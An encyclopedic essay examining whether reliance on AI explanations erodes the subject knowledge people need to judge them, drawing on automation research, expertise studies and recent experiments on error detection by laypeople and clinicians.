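# Does relying on AI explanations erode the knowledge needed to judge them?

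## The argument and where it comes from

AI-mediated understanding is the grasp of a subject that a person gets mainly by reading summaries and explanations from an AI system. People use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to make sense of contracts, medical results, scientific papers and computer code, often in fields where they have no training. One objection is that people who come to depend on AI explanations will gradually lose the ability to judge them. Telling a sound explanation from a faulty one takes some knowledge of the subject, and people mostly acquire that knowledge by doing the work that the AI system now does for them. Researchers who study automation have made arguments of this form since the early 1980s, and several authors have revived them since 2025 with AI in mind.

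*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a security engineer who called a solution proposed by Claude, the company's AI model, "really smart in the dangerous way" and compared it to the work of a gifted but inexperienced colleague. The engineer had to decide whether to accept it, and had enough experience to see the danger. A newcomer could have followed every step and found nothing to object to, without working out whether the proposal was right. Readers of AI explanations can likewise follow them without checking them. In the company's staff survey, 42% of respondents used Claude every day to help them understand existing code.

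### Four premises and a conclusion

Set out in steps, the argument has four premises, each of which someone could reasonably doubt.

1. Checking an explanation takes subject knowledge, meaning knowledge of the field that the explanation is about. (Knowing how AI systems work is a different thing.) It is open to dispute how much knowledge this takes, and whether a reader can get by on other signs of reliability.
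2. People build subject knowledge, and keep it, through unassisted practice: they do the task themselves, without an AI system producing the answer. A sceptic will ask whether a good explanation could teach them as much.
3. Reliance on AI displaces unassisted practice. It might instead free people to practise something harder.
4. People who know less rely on AI more and check it less. But a novice might also be warier than an expert.

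The conclusion is that relying on AI for understanding erodes the knowledge people need to judge its explanations, and that the damage compounds. If checking takes knowledge, practice supplies that knowledge and AI displaces the practice, then relying on AI makes people worse at checking, but their ability could fall to a lower level and stay there. The damage compounds only if the last premise also holds, that knowing less leads people to rely more on AI.

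The argument needs all four premises, which are less likely to be true together than any one is alone. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%. The premises can also be partly true. If subject knowledge helps with checking but isn't essential, or if AI displaces only some practice, a milder version of the conclusion still holds, though how mild would have to be measured.

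Psychologists call the habit behind the displacement cognitive offloading, the use of an outside aid to reduce the mental work a task demands. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it more narrowly as physical action that reduces a task's mental demands, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated image or setting a phone to announce an appointment. Neither example is troubling. A person doesn't need to be good at mental rotation, for instance, to see that the image is now upright. Offloading threatens people's ability to check a result only when doing the work themselves was what kept them able to judge it.

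### Bainbridge's operators

The classic statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It considers the operators of process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, after a computer has taken over the normal running of the process. The operator must still check that the computer is working properly and step in when it is not. Both duties require the skills of someone who runs the process by hand, which the operator no longer does.

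Physical skills decay without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with few adjustments and a smooth change in output, while an inexperienced operator makes the output swing around the target. A once experienced operator who has been monitoring for a long time may handle the plant like a beginner again. This loss of skill through disuse is called deskilling. It shows when the skill is most needed, because an operator takes over only when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling.

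The knowledge needed to diagnose a fault also suffers without use, for two reasons. First, how efficiently people retrieve something from long-term memory depends on how often they use it. Bainbridge asks her readers to think of a school subject they passed an exam in and have ignored since. Second, knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through use, with feedback on whether it worked. People taught it in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand or remember much of it.

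The first people to monitor an automated plant are its former manual operators, who do the job well because they are, in Bainbridge's phrase, "riding on their skills". The most important consequence for AI explanations is that later generations of operators will never build those skills, because a machine will have done the work during their years of training. An organisation could overlook this for a long time, since its monitors would go on performing well until the last of the former manual operators retired.

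Bainbridge also argued that monitoring a control computer is an impossible task in itself. Companies install the computer because it makes decisions faster than the operator and takes more variables into account. The operator therefore cannot check each decision, and can judge only whether the decisions seem broadly acceptable. But if the company turned to a computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should determine which of the computer's decisions to accept.

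Two remarks late in the paper apply most closely to a person reading an AI explanation. Bainbridge writes that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in being "intelligent". She also cites research finding that people remember information better the more they have had to process it for meaning, and wonders how much operators will learn about a plant from displays so well designed that they can take in the information without thinking. A clear, fluent summary from a language model is that kind of display.

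Bainbridge offers the remark about displays as speculation, and much of the rest is reasoning from a modest number of earlier studies of operators and pilots. She presents the claim about later generations as "some concern" and gives no measurements to support it. The analogy with AI explanations is also imperfect. Her operators often had only seconds or minutes to act, and she concludes that people who work without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Someone reading an AI summary of a tax rule can usually spend an afternoon on it. But a plant gives signals, such as an alarm or a drifting output, whereas a wrong account of a tax rule may have no visible consequence for years. Her operators also did not choose how far to rely on the computer, because the designers had decided that for them. She does not argue that ignorance itself leads people to rely more on the machine.

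### Two recent paradoxes

Anthropic's researchers raised a similar worry after surveying 132 of the company's engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewing 53 of them in depth, and analysing 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their work on average, up from 28% a year earlier. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, so most of this use involved some supervision. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision" in which using Claude effectively requires supervising it, and supervising it requires "the very coding skills that may atrophy from AI overuse".

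The interviews contain a plausible account of how that would happen. A programmer who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of documentation and code that turns out to be irrelevant, but learns how the system works along the way. One engineer said that Claude goes straight to the fault, so the programmer learns much less about the system. Another engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asks AI how to use it, and admits to lacking the expertise as a result. A senior engineer uses AI mainly where they already know what the answer should look like, and credits that knowledge to having learned the trade "the hard way". They think that if they were starting out now, it would take deliberate effort to keep improving.

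Other interviewees were not worried. One felt that testing ideas faster had, if anything, sped up their learning. Another admitted that their skills were atrophying but did not mind, because the skills could come back if needed. A third doubted that programming would ever return to the way it was. The last two views address the fear that engineers will one day have to write code alone again, but not the worry about supervision, which arises every time an engineer approves Claude's work. An interviewee who was troubled by the paradox made the same distinction, saying that the loss of skill mattered less for working independently than for using AI safely on important tasks.

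The study is weak evidence. Anthropic recorded employees' impressions and did not test whether their skills had declined. The respondents work for the company that makes Claude and did not answer anonymously, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. The conflict of interest does lend some weight to the complaints, since staff had more reason to praise Claude than to admit that it was making them worse at their jobs.

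*The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 article published by the World Economic Forum, uses the same argument to criticise AI law. The views are the author's, not the Forum's. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The author objects that overseers build and maintain their competence through practice, and that the AI system now does the work that gave them that practice. Better AI can then weaken oversight, because people hand more work to a more capable system and the overseer has fewer occasions to exercise judgement. The article's main example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and writes none. The author asks at what point the lawyer loses the feel for a strategic omission.

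The lawyer is hypothetical, so the example illustrates the author's fear without showing that it happens. The claim that oversight risk rises with capability also needs qualification. Suppose a system gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and its user catches half of the errors, so five get through. If a later system gets 2 in 100 wrong and its user, now badly out of practice, catches none, only two get through. The user is better off despite being worse at checking. The paradox is a problem where errors remain common or where rare errors do serious harm.

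The article also draws on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. In flight simulators, professional pilots failed to act on problems that the automated system had missed, or followed its faulty prompts without cross-checking. The author gives error rates of around 55% in scenarios where the pilots could have checked information that would have exposed the mistake. Those pilots knew how to read their instruments, so automation bias can mislead people whose subject knowledge is intact, and evidence for it is not by itself evidence that reliance erodes knowledge.

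Researchers on human oversight have taken up both parts of the argument. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that a person can intervene only with enough understanding to recognise when action is needed and enough control to take it. This is a conceptual point and leaves open how much understanding is enough. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on a user's behalf. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that people who learn a task with an agent may never develop the foundational skills that expertise requires.

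### Explanations as a remedy

These authors mostly have workplaces in mind. The stakes grow if AI systems come to run much of what governs the lives of people outside those workplaces, a possibility that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) examine in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human labour and thought. As AI replaces both, that dependence weakens, and people could lose their influence gradually, without machines suddenly seizing power.

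Losing understanding is part of this decline. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that an economy run by AI might become too complex for people to make informed decisions in it. Government decisions might also become too complex for people to review, and any review might "depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". Citizens might be unable to navigate the law without AI assistance.

An obvious response is to have AI systems explain these institutions to the people who live under them. Kulveit and colleagues propose something close to this, requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable so that people can continue to navigate law, institutional processes and science autonomously. Whether this works depends on whether people who rely on the explanations remain autonomous. A citizen who asks an AI system what a new regulation means gets an answer but also gets a little less practice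 in reading regulations. If the four premises hold, after some years she is better informed than she would have been without the system, but she can no longer tell whether its account leaves something out.

Two patterns in Kulveit and colleagues' paper resemble this argument, though they do not make it about explanations. One is burden-shifting, in which people who rely on the state to protect them from an economy run by AI become more dependent on the state, which is also under pressure to adopt AI. The other, which they call anticipatory disinvestment, occurs when firms and individuals who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in the human skill, which makes the switch to AI more necessary when it comes. Practice in a field could therefore dwindle before AI had become any good at it.

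The larger scenario is contested. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios of this type, including that of Kulveit and colleagues. The question about explanations does not depend on that dispute. Even if human institutions kept all their present power, it would still arise for a town councillor who followed a planning case only through AI summaries.

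## What a person must know to check an explanation

The argument's first premise is that checking an explanation takes subject knowledge. How much depends on what the reader is checking for, since an explanation can go wrong in at least four ways. Suppose an AI system tells a tenant that landlords who keep a deposit for more than 30 days owe a penalty, that her landlord has kept hers for 40 days, and that she can therefore claim the penalty.

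A person without legal training can read a legal explanation carefully and check whether its conclusion follows from the statements before it. She can also check whether the stated facts are true by finding and reading the rule. This may take her an hour, but she can do it if the rule is in plain words.

She will find it much harder to tell whether the explanation leaves out anything important. Perhaps the law excuses a landlord whose tenant left no forwarding address. To notice that the explanation omits this exception, she would need to know already that it exists, or at least that rules of this kind tend to have exceptions and where lawyers look for them. This is the hardest of the four checks because a sceptical reader can look up a false statement, but nothing on the page signals an omission.

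An explanation can also be correct and complete but not apply to the case. If the tenant rented a room in the landlord's own home, a different law might govern the deposit. She knows the facts of her tenancy but not which ones matter legally, so she may never have told the AI system where the room was. To check whether the explanation fits her case, she needs to know when the rule applies.

### Two hospitals

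In a second invented example, a patient asks an AI system which of two hospitals is safer. It recommends Hospital A, correctly citing patient death rates last year of 3.9% at Hospital A and 16.1% at Hospital B.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 9 deaths among 900 (1%) | 1 death among 200 (0.5%) |
| Severe cases | 30 deaths among 100 (30%) | 160 deaths among 800 (20%) |
| All patients | 39 deaths among 1,000 (3.9%) | 161 deaths among 1,000 (16.1%) |

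B does better with both mild and severe cases. Its overall death rate is higher only because it treats eight times as many severe cases. At A's death rates, 242 of B's patients would have died instead of 161.

A novice who sees only the AI system's answer can confirm the two overall rates by looking them up. The conclusion also seems to follow, since a safer hospital ought to lose fewer patients. A suspicious novice might wonder why B loses four times as many, but the obvious answer would be that B is a bad hospital.

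A statistics student would know that a comparison of totals can reverse when the groups behind the totals differ in size, a pattern called Simpson's paradox. The student would ask for a breakdown and see that B comes out ahead. They would also see that B's lead among mild cases could easily be chance, because one more death would have brought its rate level with A's. The gap among severe cases is harder to put down to chance. But the student can't know from statistics alone which breakdown to ask for, such as one by severity, age, or time of year.

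A clinician would think of severity at once, perhaps without having heard of Simpson's paradox. They might know that B is the regional centre where other hospitals send their worst cases. They would also know to ask when each hospital grades its patients, which the student can't tell from the table. If B grades them late, after slow treatment has made mild cases worse, then B caused some of its 800 severe cases, and the AI system's verdict might be right after all.

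Hospital A's overall death rate of 3.9% doesn't match the risk for either group of patients there, which is 1% for a mild case and 30% for a severe one. A patient with a severe case should strongly prefer B, while for a mild case the difference is one death in 200, and the evidence for it is thin. Even with the whole table, the patient who asked can't tell which row applies without knowing how doctors would grade their illness.

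### What experts see in a problem

The clinician in this example reads "16.1%" as a fact about which patients B admits. Experts differ from novices in much the same way when they read physics problems, as Chi, Feltovich and Glaser found in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981). They asked eight advanced PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems by similarity of solution, without pencil or paper.

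The undergraduates and the PhD students made about the same number of piles. The undergraduates sorted by what they could see in the text. All eight paired two problems about rotating discs, and seven of the eight paired two about blocks on an inclined plane. The PhD students paired problems that looked nothing alike but could be solved with the same physical law, such as the conservation of energy. They also took longer on the first sort, averaging 18 minutes compared with 12 for the undergraduates.

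The researchers then wrote 20 new problems that varied the objects and the underlying law separately. A student who had taken one mechanics course sorted these entirely by their surface features. He filed two problems under conservation of energy because their wording mentioned energy, although both solutions required conservation of momentum. A reader who sorts problems this way could easily accept an AI explanation that applies the wrong law, as long as it mentions the right objects.

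To tell whether an explanation fits a case, a reader must know the conditions for using the laws it relies on. Eight novices and eight graduate students circled the words that helped them judge how hard a physics problem was. The graduate students' words were almost always a subset of the novices', but the two groups used the words differently. Two physicists who explained how they chose a method cited features that the problem never states, such as the absence of outside forces, which two novices almost never did. An expert who talked for three minutes about inclined planes named the laws that might apply and the conditions for using each, while a novice described the plane, the block and the friction and mentioned a law only at the end.

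The later parts of this work rest on very few people, sometimes only two experts and two novices, and nobody in it had to find a mistake in an explanation. The contrast between experts and novices may also be less sharp than this work suggests. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh gave three introductory classes a similar sorting task that included some of the original problems, and their findings contrast with those of Chi and colleagues.

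### Doing and judging

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that the skills people need to perform well in a field are often the same ones they use to evaluate performance, their own or anyone else's. For example, the knowledge that lets someone write a grammatical sentence also lets them notice an ungrammatical one.

One experiment in Kruger and Dunning's "Unskilled and Unaware of It" (1999) comes close to testing how well people check explanations. They gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question grammar test, and some weeks later asked 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter to mark five classmates' tests. The top group's marks had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, against 0.37 for the bottom group. The weaker students' marks were off by an average of about 3.5 questions per test, and the stronger students' by about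 1.8. The students who knew less grammar were worse at judging it, though they did better than they would have by guessing.

The paper is best known for finding that, across its tests of humour, grammar and logic, people in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning concluded that these people's incompetence also kept them from recognising it. Critics reply that the pattern could be purely statistical. Test scores depend partly on luck, and people in the bottom quarter have had some bad luck on average. That bad luck doesn't affect their estimates of themselves, so the estimates tend to be higher than the scores. If most people also rate themselves a little above average, the lowest scorers will seem to judge themselves worst, even if they are no worse at it than anyone else. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) give one such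 explanation in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*.

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) tested the objection in *Skill and self-knowledge* by having 151 university students and graduates solve visual reasoning puzzles. To remove the effect of luck, they measured each person's skill on one set of puzzles and the accuracy of their self-assessment on another. The least skilled still overestimated themselves the most, but because their scores were low, not because they lacked insight. Participants also rated their confidence after each of 90 answers, and weak performers were less confident than strong ones.

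Even so, the objection does not show that novices can check explanations well. In the same experiment, weaker performers were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and this ability was closely correlated with skill at the puzzles (about 0.66). McIntosh and colleagues find this unsurprising, since a person who lacks the information to find the answer also lacks the information to know whether they have found it. The first premise requires only that novices have this difficulty judging answers. Whether they are also arrogant matters more for the fourth premise, about who relies on AI most, and people with low confidence in their own answers could either be wary of an AI system or defer to it.

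### Explanations that are cheap to check

The students who marked grammar tests saw only answers. An AI explanation also gives reasons, which might supply the knowledge that the reader lacks. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that reasons help a person decide whether to accept an AI system's answer only to the extent that they make it easier to check whether the answer is correct.

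In their clearest example, an AI system claims that a path leads from the entrance of a maze to its exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the system or solve the maze. If the system draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds and needs to solve the maze only if the path runs through a wall. For some computational problems, too, finding a solution may take an enormous search but checking one is quick.

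Most of the explanations that researchers have tested don't give a reader enough to check the AI's answer. For example, a system might call a film review positive and highlight the words that led it to that answer, such as "wowed" and "engaging". Those words are positive, but the review goes on to call the film terrible, and the reader has to read all of it to find out. Fok and Weld call such explanations "plausible but wrong". Highlighting works better for a simple question of fact. If a system answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and shows a sentence from a trusted source that gives his birthplace, the reader can check the answer from that sentence alone.

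Fok and Weld reviewed 29 published experimental results to see whether people working with an AI system did better than either the people or the system alone. The combination did better in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanations allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, it also did better when people saw only the system's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. The results fit the theory strikingly well, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations counted as verifiable, and the results were already published when they did so. Experiments with language models have since given the theory some support. For example, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that 19 students judged answers to maths problems no better with written justifications than without.

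The theory still requires subject knowledge. Fok and Weld note that a person can verify an answer only if they know enough about the task to recognise a solution. In the maze, they need to know that a path may not cross a wall, which everyone knows. In law or medicine, how to recognise a good answer may be most of what a specialist learns.

A variation on the maze shows why omissions are hard to catch. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI system is asked which is nearest to the start. It names one and draws a valid path to it, but the reader can't tell whether another exit is nearer without working out the other two routes. Fok and Weld predict, but have not tested, that this explanation would not help and that one showing the shortest path to every exit would. The patient choosing a hospital has the same problem. If the AI system had printed the table, the patient could have checked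 with simple arithmetic that B does better in both groups. But the system would have had to include the right breakdown, and even with the figures by severity, the patient can't tell whether a further split by age would reverse the comparison again.

### Judging what one cannot do

Recognising a solution evidently takes less knowledge than finding one, so the first premise is false if it means that only people who can do the work can check it. Film critics judge films they could not direct, and football referees rule on players they could not keep up with. Fok and Weld cite older research on group problem-solving, in which a group accepts a correct answer only if the members who could not have found it know enough to recognise it.

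The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do original work in a field, from interactional expertise, which outsiders can reach, a distinction they restate in *Expertise Revisited I* (2015). In *spot the physicist*, a reviewer of their book for Physics World explained interactional expertise as fluency in the language of a specialism but not in its practice. People acquire it by spending a long time among practitioners and talking with them.

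Collins is their best-known example. He began studying the physicists who search for gravitational waves in 1972, at first travelling between laboratories to interview them, as he recalls in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016). More than 30 years later he answered seven questions set by an expert in the field. According to *Faking it for physicists* (2006), his answers convinced a panel of physicists that he was an experienced gravitational-wave physicist. Collins believes the test shows that peer reviewers and science journalists can also gain this kind of expertise in subjects they have never formally studied and cannot practise.

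If Collins is right, a person can learn to judge work in a field without ever doing it. But he had a great deal of subject knowledge, which took him decades to acquire. The test also involved one man and seven questions, and the judges assessed whether he sounded like a physicist, not whether he could catch an error in someone else's explanation. The concept is also disputed. Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) argue for a broader definition that more people would meet, while other critics hold that deep understanding always rests on practice.

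The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. A reader can check an explanation without being able to do the work, but needs to know a good deal about the work, particularly to notice what is missing or whether the explanation fits the case. Nobody has said how much is enough. A reviewer for American Scientist complained that a juror, voter or patient cannot learn from the theory how much interactional expertise would be adequate, or which experts to trust. People without years to learn a field usually judge the source by indirect evidence, such as its track record, instead of checking the explanation.

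Interactional expertise also depends on other people's practice. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* describes it as learned through "linguistic socialisation among the practitioners". Collins could learn to discuss physics by talking with physicists because they could do physics and correct his mistakes. If the physicists had handed their calculations to an AI system and lost the skill, an outsider could still have learned their vocabulary, but they would have been less able to correct any mistakes.

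## Who catches wrong AI explanations in experiments

Researchers can test how well people check AI output by showing them answers the researchers know are wrong and counting how many they recognise as wrong. The share a person recognises is called error detection, and accepting a wrong answer is called overreliance.

Overall accuracy can hide poor error detection. If an AI gets 90 of 100 answers right, a reader who accepts every answer will judge 90 correctly and catch none of the 10 errors.

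### Scoring a justification

Zhu and colleagues designed a score that gives such a reader no credit. It measures error verifiability, meaning how well a written justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. A rater first sees only a question and the AI system's answer, and says whether the answer is right. The same rater or a comparable one then gives a second verdict with the justification in view. The truth and the first verdict together sort the answers into four cells. Each cell's score (v₁ to v₄) is the share of its answers that the rater judges correctly with the justification, and the overall score is the plain average:

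v_bal = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4

Suppose that 10 answers in 100 are wrong and that the verdicts fall as follows.

| Cell | Answers | First verdict | Correct verdicts with the justification | Cell score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 wrong | accept | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 6 wrong | reject | 3 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 10 right | reject | 6 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 80 right | accept | 76 | 0.95 |

The average is 0.575. A rater who accepted everything would score 0 in the first two cells and 1 in the last two, for an average of 0.5. A rater who tossed a coin would also be expected to average 0.5, as would one whose verdicts were never affected by the justification.

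The rater in this example gets 86 verdicts right both before and after reading the justifications, but catches six wrong answers before and only four after. The score is still above 0.5 because the justifications also led the rater to accept six right answers they had first rejected. Assessing error detection therefore requires looking at the two cells of wrong answers as well as the average.

Zhu and colleagues studied 19 students who had passed a short test of judging AI solutions to maths problems. Each student then judged 16 answers to competition problems, half of them wrong, with at most four minutes for each and no scratch paper. They judged correctly 83.6% of the time (127 verdicts) when they saw only the answer and 80.9% of the time (123 verdicts) when they also saw the justification. That gap is too small to show that the justifications did harm. The result may not hold for readers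 who can't follow the maths, since the entry test excluded them.

Three small commercial language models supplied the rest of the ratings in place of people. In an earlier comparison, their verdicts had agreed moderately well with the students' (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

With these raters, Zhu and colleagues followed an open model, Tulu3.1-8B, through post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Its accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose from 32% to 88%. Its verifiability score on these problems rose from 0.74 to 0.84, although Zhu and colleagues describe verifiability as stagnant over these stages. The whole gain in verifiability came from right answers, which the raters accepted more readily. Their scores on wrong answers fell. The clearest loss followed a stage that trains the model on which answers people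 prefer. Before this stage, seeing the justification let raters catch 72% of the wrong answers they had at first accepted. After it, they caught 60%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this training makes wrong justifications more fluent, which removes cues that they are wrong.

Raters also tended to be worse at holding to their rejections of wrong answers when the answers came from larger models. On exam questions from many academic subjects, raters who had rejected a wrong answer from DeepSeek-V3, a large model, still rejected it only 28% of the time once they had the model's justification. For OLMo2-7B, a much smaller model, the figure was 84%. DeepSeek-V3 got 83% of the questions right and OLMo2-7B only 56%. Based on these figures and those for the wrong answers that raters accepted at first, raters would accept roughly 12 to 16 wrong answers in every 100 answers from DeepSeek-V3, against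 7 to 23 from OLMo2-7B. It is therefore unclear whether fewer errors would get past raters with the more accurate model.

There are two reasons to discount this result. A strong model's remaining errors are probably on the hardest questions, where any rater would struggle. The model raters could also reason before judging an answer on its own, but had to reply immediately when they saw the justification, which may explain some of the drop in rejections. Zhu and colleagues chose this arrangement because its verdicts came closest to the students'.

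Rewriting the justifications in numbered steps, in plainer language or in a less certain tone did not reliably help. Having a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones in the text did work on factual questions, but the subject knowledge then came from a second AI system, which the reader would also have to trust.

### Explanations and sources

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the American public to review facts that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. The researchers had swapped about 30% of the facts for plausible false ones. In one article, for example, scientists fed predators to keep them away from a rare bird's nests, and the share of nests lost to predators fell from 53% to 22%. In the false version, breeding success rose by 35%. One group could open the whole article, a second saw the three paragraphs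 that best matched the AI system's answer, and a third saw an explanation by a language model.

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (approximate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The last row follows from the two above it, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, and they were about equally confident. But the people who read explanations caught only about half as many errors as the others, and made up for it by accepting nearly every right answer. The gap was widest for answers that summarised or listed several things, and small for simple facts such as a study's location.

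The design made it hard for explanations to help. Irons and colleagues instructed the language model to justify whatever answer it received, although it sometimes generated arguments against false answers anyway. Participants had read that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so they had reason to think they were getting a second opinion. They could not open the article to check the explanation.

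In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people without special training eight claims from fact-checking datasets, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it. An AI system gave a verdict on each claim, and half of the verdicts were wrong. All participants could open the two documents each verdict was based on. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

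Participants used a wrong verdict 39% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty, and 36% with neither. These differences could easily be chance. People were wary without an explanation, and explanations did not make them noticeably less wary. But participants also declined to use 27% of the right verdicts, so doing more research did not always mean they had spotted an error.

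Explanations seem to be most harmful when people read them instead of the source. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the source was one click away and nearly everyone opened at least one document, but explanations still reduced how much people read. In the group without explanations, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them. The drop could be larger outside an experiment, where opening a source takes more effort.

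People with access to other sources do not always use them well. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. A chatbot gave each person three wrong answers, and they were free to search the web. Some checked regardless of the question, and others trusted the chatbot by default. Whether people checked depended mainly on existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots. People who knew more about chatbots, which is different from knowing the subject, were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

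In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review related experiments and also conclude that citing sources tends to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone can make people rely more on right and wrong answers alike. They add that most studies record whether people followed the AI system, but few record whether people doubted it or tried to check its answer. A person may reject a wrong answer on a hunch without checking it, or doubt it and use it anyway.

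### What expertise adds

All of these participants were members of the public or students. If checking takes subject knowledge, specialists should catch more errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the best-known test, a 2023 experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists at three levels of experience read 50 mammograms and placed each in a standard category. They saw category suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

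In another experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans with and without AI findings. Some findings were false alarms that marked harmless variations in the arteries. The table shows how often radiologists categorised a mammogram correctly, and how often readers rated a brain scan with a false alarm as unremarkable.

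| Experience | Mammograms, right suggestion | Mammograms, wrong suggestion | Brain scans, no AI | Brain scans, AI false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments. With the mammograms, only the very experienced group benefited much, and even they were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so those cases alone would not have revealed the difference. These figures do not show how the radiologists would have done without AI. Part of the drop in accuracy when the suggestion was wrong may be the loss of help from correct suggestions, and the wrong suggestions may have come with harder images. *Developing, Purchasing,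 Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, cites the experiment in questioning the hope that radiologists and AI tools will catch each other's errors.

The false alarms on brain scans did not change how often very experienced readers called a scan unremarkable, but with only 30 readings at each level of experience, a modest effect could have gone undetected. The result may also reflect a difference between the tasks. An AI finding on a brain scan points to a spot that an expert can inspect, while a mammogram category sums up the whole image. If, as Fok and Weld argue, explanations help only when they make an answer easier to check, experts should do better with the brain scans, but neither experiment tested this.

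*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. It also describes a simulated diagnosis study in which wrong AI advice lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals below their baseline.

Experts are vulnerable to AI mistakes that resemble their own. Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, describe an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image, first alone and then after seeing an AI estimate. The experts gave more weight to an inaccurate AI estimate when its error was in line with their own first error. An expert who uses an AI system for a second opinion could easily mistake such agreement for confirmation.

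### Experts reading AI-written judgements

The radiologists and pathologists saw a category, a mark or a number. Experiments in which experts assess a language model's written output are closer to the case of AI explanations, but their results are not much more encouraging. *EduPanel* (2026) presents a system in which three language-model agents evaluate teaching videos. Its researchers planted errors in the system's output and asked experts how far they agreed with each item. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 51% of the false positives, where a system reports something that isn't there, and 40% of the false negatives, where it misses something that is. This fits the idea that omissions are harder to notice, though the gap is modest.

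After seeing the system's ratings, the experts revised only 21% of their own where its output was wrong and 17% where it was right. The low revision rate is less worrying than the detection rate, because an expert who sees that the system is wrong has no reason to move towards its rating, and one who misses the error may still keep a sound rating of their own.

Seeing a model's reasoning does not necessarily help experts. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases, then tried again after seeing a language model's response. When the response was biased, their answers often stayed the same or got worse. This effect was no smaller on a third attempt, after they had seen the model's reasoning. Its size is highly uncertain (odds ratio 46, 95% confidence interval from about 6 to nearly 5,900). The physicians tended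 to rate the biased responses neutral or negative, so they may have sensed a problem without being able to correct it.

The most reassuring result comes from a trial that planted no errors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists working with AMIE, a medical language model, reported clinically significant hallucinations (made-up content) in 6.5% of its responses. The researchers conclude that cardiologists usually identify such errors, and that those working with the model made fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% excludes any hallucinations the cardiologists missed. The paper's examples were also errors that a doctor can check against the patient's file, such as a claim that a heart scan showed a particular abnormality that the scan report did not mention.

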